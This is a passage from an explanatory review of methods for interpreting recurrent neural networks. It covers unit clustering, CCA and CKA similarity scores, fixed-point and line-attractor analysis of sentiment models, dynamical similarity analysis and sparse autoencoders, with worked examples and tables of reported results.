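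The researchers clustered the units by their task variances and found about 15 clusters in one network. To test what each cluster contributed, they disabled it by setting all its outgoing weights to zero. One cluster mattered specifically for tasks that require a response in the opposite direction to the stimulus. Two others mattered for decisions, one for each of the two kinds of stimulus.

The researchers report that the results held in independently trained networks with the same settings. They also compared each unit's part in two tasks:

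$$\text{FTV} = \frac{TV(A) - TV(B)}{TV(A) + TV(B)},$$

where $TV$ is the task variance. A unit with a task variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B scores 0.8, so it mostly serves A. The distribution of these scores in one network closely matched the average over 20 networks. This check doesn't require matching units, because it asks only whether each network has similar proportions of specialised and shared units.

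The clusters were much less stable when the settings changed. The researchers trained 256 networks with different combinations of settings, and those that learned all the tasks had between 2 and 30 clusters. The activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its value, made the most difference. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) or softplus (a smoother version of ReLU) had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that can't go below zero, had only two. Two was the smallest number the method could return, so these networks may have had no real clusters.

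This matters for text models because plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs normally use tanh. However, none of the plain networks with either version of tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the low counts come from GRUs. The results may also differ for language, where the model doesn't have a fixed set of tasks.

The same tasks can also produce different groups of units depending on how the network learns them. When networks learned all the tasks together, many units served only one of two related decision tasks. When networks learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects earlier learning, most units served both.

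Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) followed up this work in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, using networks that learned 15 tasks. In every network design they explored, tasks with a common element, such as remembering a direction, reused the same pattern of activity. But clusters of units produced these patterns only when the units' activity couldn't go below zero. A tanh network, whose units can go below zero, may therefore reuse patterns in a similar way without having clusters that a tool like RNNVis could display. Disabling clusters again harmed some tasks and not others.

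Later experiments have disabled clusters in more biologically realistic networks. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* also describes the reverse test, leaving only one cluster active, and reports that a cluster's role in a task could differ considerably between two kinds of input. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five tasks, but the researchers disabled clusters in only one representative network. This can show that clusters matter in that network, but it can't show whether disabling the corresponding clusters in the other 19 would have the same effects.

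### Different activation functions, different solutions

In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) compared six network designs, and their results also show how much repeated runs differ. The designs used ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units, each with and without a rule that makes every unit either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, as most brain cells are. For each design, they trained 100 networks of 100 units and analysed the best 50. The other 50 gave similar results.

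They summarised each unit's activity over all trials in ten numbers, so each network became a cloud of 100 points in ten dimensions. To compare two networks, they rotated or mirrored one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible, allowing several units to share a counterpart. The remaining error was the distance between the networks. The rotation makes this measure more lenient than correlation, because two networks can count as similar if their units form the same arrangement, even if the individual units respond to different things.

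In a decision task where a cue determines whether the network must judge motion or colour, four of the six designs formed their own groups on a map of these distances, and the two tanh designs shared another. Tanh networks were furthest from the rest. The difference between activation functions was therefore generally larger than the difference between runs. It was already visible in untrained networks and increased with training, so some of it comes from the activation functions themselves rather than from learning.

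To find out whether the networks also solved the task differently, Tolmachev and Engel fitted a simplified eight-node circuit to each of the ten best networks of every design. The cue suppressed the nodes for the irrelevant signal in ReLU and sigmoid networks, but in tanh networks it pushed them close to their maximum, where more input hardly changes them.

The two solutions work equally well on signals of ordinary strength. If the irrelevant signal is much stronger than in training, it should eventually overcome the suppression in a ReLU or sigmoid network but have no effect in a tanh network. Simulations confirmed both predictions. The plain network, GRU and LSTM that the RNNVis expert compared all use tanh, so this result can't explain the differences between them. But the same kind of test could show whether those differences affect what the models do.

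## What do comparisons of the whole hidden state show that unit clusters miss?

Unit clusters reveal a property only if it visibly affects single units. A network can also store a property in a combination of units, each of which may look almost unrelated to it.

Suppose the sentiment of a text contributes +0.1 or −0.1 to each of two units. A second quantity, unrelated to sentiment, varies evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, and the network adds it to unit 1 and subtracts it from unit 2. Here are four texts.

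| Sentiment | Other quantity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Negative | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Positive | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Negative | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The sum of the two units identifies the sentiment every time, but the best threshold on either unit alone is right only 56% of the time. On a plot with one unit on each axis, sentiment changes along the diagonal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between each unit's values in positive and negative texts is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a display of single units would show both as only weakly related to sentiment.

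### Are single units the right thing to read?

The update rules favour storing a quantity in a single unit. In an LSTM, the forget gate multiplies each entry of the cell state separately. Suppose the two units above are cells with the values 0.7 and −0.5, and the network needs to keep the sentiment and erase the other quantity. Both cells should then become 0.1. The second forget gate would have to be −0.2, which is impossible because gates lie between 0 and 1. If each quantity had its own cell, the network could open one gate and shut the other. The quotation cells and number units described earlier fit this argument, since both have to hold one piece of information while other things change.

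The tanh function also acts on each unit separately. If we rotate the values (1, 0) by 45 degrees and then apply tanh, we get (0.61, 0.61), but if we apply tanh first, we get (0.54, 0.54). A rotated copy of a plain network is therefore generally not another plain network. The order matters less for units whose values stay small, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero.

On the other hand, the output scores and the gates are computed from weighted sums of the hidden units, so they can use a direction that combines several units as easily as a single unit. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that we can multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ without changing what the next layer computes. This shows that the next layer doesn't depend on the choice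 of coordinates, but the same doesn't follow for a recurrent layer as a whole, because it also has to produce its next state through tanh or the gates.

So we should expect both kinds of code. The sentiment unit, for example, was unusually informative, but a classifier did almost as well without it.

### Two scores for comparing layers

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare two layers without matching their units. Both networks read the same text, which gives two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per time step and one column per unit. The researcher first subtracts each column's average from its entries.

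CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units in $X$ and a weighted sum of the units in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones in its own network. The average of these correlations, $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p$, is one common score:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i,$$

where $p$ is the number of units in the smaller layer. The linear version of CKA is

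$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high if pairs of time steps that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

Shuffling a network's units or reversing some of their signs could alter the display in RNNVis, but it changes neither the CCA score nor the CKA score. Only CKA depends on the relative sizes of the units' activity. Suppose network A has one unit at ±1 for singular and plural subjects, and another at ±0.1 for text inside and outside quotations. Network B has the same two units with the sizes swapped. If the four combinations are equally common, CCA gives a perfect score of 1, because correlations don't depend on scale. CKA gives 0.02, because the largest differences in A are small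 in B.

Whether CKA or CCA gives the better answer depends on how the networks use these units. If the outgoing weights compensate for the different sizes, the networks may behave alike, and CKA is misleading. But CCA counts tiny variations as much as large ones, even though a network may never use them. Kornblith and colleagues prefer CKA, partly because the hidden states of networks trained from different starting weights vary most along similar directions.

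CCA is also unreliable on short recordings. If the layers have 600 units and the recording has 500 steps, two unrelated networks will generally get a perfect score. The usual remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first discards the directions in which each layer varies least. CKA scores are also too high on short recordings, a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. Two 600-unit layers of independent random noise have a CKA of about 0.5 over 600 steps and 0.06 over 10,000. Short recordings are easy to avoid with text, where a million steps is common.

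### Fixed points

CCA and CKA treat the time steps as separate examples and don't use their order. Fixed-point analysis instead examines how the state changes from one step to the next. Write the network's update as $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that stays the same when the input is zero. To find one, the researcher starts from a state that the network visited on real text and adjusts it to minimise

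$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of units. Repeating this from many starting states gives a map of the places where the network can rest.

Close to a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the update:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t.$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the distance from the fixed point, and the two matrices contain the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state and the input. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J_{\text{rec}}$ gives the factor by which one pattern of activity grows or shrinks per step. Its time constant is

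$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|,$$

so a pattern with $\lambda = 0.9$ fades over about 9 words and one with $\lambda = 0.999$ over about 1,000.

The two-unit network from the first section shows how local this approximation is. Its only fixed point is (0, 0), where both eigenvalues have a size of exactly 1. The linear rule predicts that the state after A will circle zero forever as the network reads one B after another, but the real state gradually shrinks towards zero because tanh compresses it. The state after A is (0.76, 0.46), which is far enough from zero for this compression to matter. After the first B, the linear rule predicts (−0.08, 0.76) but the network reaches (−0.08, 0.64), an error of 18% of the state's length.

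### A line attractor in sentiment networks

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained plain networks, LSTMs, GRUs and a simpler gated design on each of three data sets and analysed the best network of each kind.

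In the main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden state. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a nearly straight line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the line, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. The output weights pointed along the line, so the state's position on it determined the classification.

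Such a line of resting states is called a line attractor. We can build one from two units with the rule $h_t = W h_{t-1} + x_t$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the word "great" moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.1), the next neutral word changes it to (0.2, 0.2), where it stays until the next sentiment word. The effect of a word that adds (0.3, −0.3) disappears after one step. The network therefore stores only the sum of the two units. If we hold either unit at zero, the other halves at every step, so an ablation would make both units seem essential, although neither can hold the memory alone.

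In the LSTM, the slowest pattern lasted for about 1,000 words and the next two for about 100. The slowest therefore outlasts the average review, which has about 175 words, and this explains how evidence from the start of a review can reach the end. The result also suggests that the two unit clusters of the first sentiment GRU in RNNVis, which may differ only in the signs of their units, could belong to a single line attractor. Ming and colleagues didn't look for fixed points, so we don't know whether that GRU had a line attractor.

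Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. Their results support this, because a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, was about as accurate as the networks.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Plain network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Simpler gated network | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
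| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

The gated networks clearly beat the bag of words only on Yelp, by 1.7 to 2.5 points. On IMDB, all four recurrent networks did worse than the bag of words. The researchers say, though, that the gated networks did a few points better, and they suspect an undiscovered mechanism for phrases such as "not bad".

A follow-up paper, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), examined such phrases. In one experiment, on an artificial task, "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" affected the next four. The trained GRU again had a line attractor, along with patterns that faded faster and represented the temporary effects of these two words. A table of average responses would not show this, because the words mainly change how the network reacts to later words.

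The linear description of the Yelp LSTM is also incomplete, although the line attractor explains the network's main strategy. The error for a single step was about 10%, even when the researchers linearised around the nearest fixed point each time. These errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

For more than two classes, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises earlier work in which networks with $N$ classes had attractors that formed an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a triangle for three classes.

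### Different geometry, similar dynamics

The same team also asked how much the internal solution depends on the network's design. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) combined four designs with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 random seeds, giving 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

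In one task, a three-bit memory, the network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to output the latest pulse on each. When compared with SVCCA, networks with the same design or activation function were more alike than networks that differed in them. But nearly all the networks had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible memory, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between the corners directed the state to the correct corner after a pulse.

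To compare these structures, the researchers started each network near one of its fixed points 100 times, recorded where the state went, and built a graph of the routes between fixed points. The graphs were very similar across designs. However, the method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number. The discarded networks made up less than 10% of the total but were the most likely to contradict the result.

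The agreement was weaker in a task where a cue tells the network which of two noisy signals to add up. All the designs used an approximate line attractor, but its structure depended on the activation function. This fits Tolmachev and Engel's finding that tanh networks solved a similar task differently from ReLU and sigmoid networks. Gated networks also spread the sum over many slow patterns, while plain networks used one.

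The study also shows how a similarity score can mislead. Measured by SVCCA, trained ReLU networks were more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks, even though only the trained networks could do the task. Someone who relied on the score would conclude that learning the task mattered less than the choice of activation function.

This matters for the comparisons in RNNVis because unit clusters depend even more on geometry than SVCCA does. SVCCA allows for different combinations of units, while the clusters depend on how activity is divided among individual units. A plain network and an LSTM with different clusters may still use the same strategy. The difference is evidence about what they learned only if it also appears in their dynamics or behaviour.

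### Measuring similarity between dynamics

Finding fixed points requires access to the trained network, and comparing them is difficult when their numbers differ. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, therefore developed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recordings. It combines each state with several earlier ones into a longer vector, which makes a linear rule more accurate. It then fits a matrix $A$ that predicts the next vector from the current one. The distance between networks $x$ and $y$ is

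$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C} \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F,$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. Suppose one network has a pattern that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and another that shrinks by 0.5. If a second network has the same two factors in the opposite order, $C$ can exchange them and the distance is 0. If both factors are 0.9 in a third network, its distance from the first is 0.4 however we rotate it.

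Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks on the three-bit memory task. A classifier identified a network's design with high accuracy from geometric distances, but did little better than chance from DSA distances. They also tested the opposite case, using three kinds of small decision-making networks with different dynamics: two stable states, a line attractor, or a single stable state. They chose the inputs so that the average paths looked the same. The geometric method could not tell the three kinds apart, but DSA did so almost perfectly because it also used the noisy variations around the average.

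The distance depends on how many earlier states the method includes and how large a matrix it fits, so distances from studies with different settings aren't comparable. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes another comparison, based on conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate if a reversible mapping turns the paths of one into those of the other.

### How much do retrained networks differ?

Retrained networks can differ even when their fixed points are similar. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) used DSA to measure the differences between networks that had the same design and task and nearly the same training error. They call this variation solution degeneracy. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 random starts for each combination of settings.

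As a baseline, the researchers split the recordings from one network into two halves and measured the distance between them. These distances were on average about a tenth of those between separately trained networks, so the networks differed by much more than sampling noise, even though they had learned the same task equally well. Ostrow and colleagues reported distances close to zero, but on a scale where a different kind of attractor gives a much larger distance.

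Huang and colleagues then changed four factors and measured how much the networks varied in their dynamics, weights and behaviour. To measure the variation in behaviour, they tested the networks on longer trials or delays than in training and calculated the spread of the errors.

| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less | More | Less |
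| Training changes internal features more | Less | More | More |
| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Regularisation (sparse or low-rank weights) | Less | Less | Less |

In the second row, networks with more similar dynamics during the training task behaved less alike on longer trials, possibly because they had overfitted. Comparing models only on familiar data can therefore be misleading. The effect of network size depends on the training method. Larger networks had less varied dynamics when the researchers controlled how much training changed the internal features, but they can have more varied dynamics without this control.

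SVCCA results didn't consistently follow these patterns, so comparing geometry and comparing dynamics can lead to different conclusions even within a single design. Most of the networks were plain recurrent networks, but the researchers also checked GRUs on one task, where making the task harder had the same effect on dynamics and weights. Language modelling is much harder than any of these tasks, which might make its solutions more uniform, but the experiments don't test this.

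Other studies found larger differences. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for the same task.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network for resembling the ones before it. These networks solved standard neuroscience tasks without using fixed points or slowly changing states to store information, and sometimes did better in difficult new conditions. The networks in the universality study may therefore agree because ordinary training tends to produce certain solutions, not because only those solutions work.

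### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A DSA distance or a CKA score doesn't show how two models differ. A distance of 0.2 could come from how they handle negation, quotations or something nobody has considered. Unit clusters at least come with lists of words. Sparse autoencoders also provide such lists, without assuming that each feature has its own unit.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe each recorded vector $h$ using a few features from a large dictionary. In one common form,

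$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at or near zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. In the example at the start of this section, (0.7, −0.5) equals 0.1 × (1, 1) plus 0.6 × (1, −1). An autoencoder that learned these two directions would separate sentiment from the other quantity.

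*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to interpret a feature. A researcher can find the inputs that activate it most strongly, or change the model's state along the feature's direction and observe the effect. The first method is much like reading an RNNVis word list and has the same weakness, so a convincing label requires the second method too. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

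Researchers have begun to apply the method to state-space models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matches features in Mamba-130m, a state-space model, with features in Pythia-70m, a transformer, that were active in the same places in a text of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). This is similar to matching units by correlation, but it uses autoencoder features instead of units.

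They report that Mamba combines features in a highly structured way specific to its design. However, they used an existing autoencoder with 32,768 features for Pythia and trained their own with 12,288 features for Mamba. An autoencoder with more features may split one broad feature into several narrow ones, which would look like a difference between the models. The researchers acknowledge this problem but argue that the pattern in Mamba doesn't depend on the number of features. Training autoencoders of several sizes on both models would test that argument.

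The comparison also used the vectors that pass between Mamba's layers, not the state that carries information from word to word. Those vectors depend on the carried state but may leave out information the model is storing for later, just as an LSTM's hidden state can mask a large cell state. *WriteSAE* (2026) develops sparse autoencoders for the recurrent state itself.

Training the autoencoder adds another source of randomness. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can function well without having reproducible features, and cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different ones. If a feature is found in Mamba but not in Pythia, the autoencoder's random seed could therefore be the reason. The retraining baseline has to include retrained autoencoders as well as retrained models.
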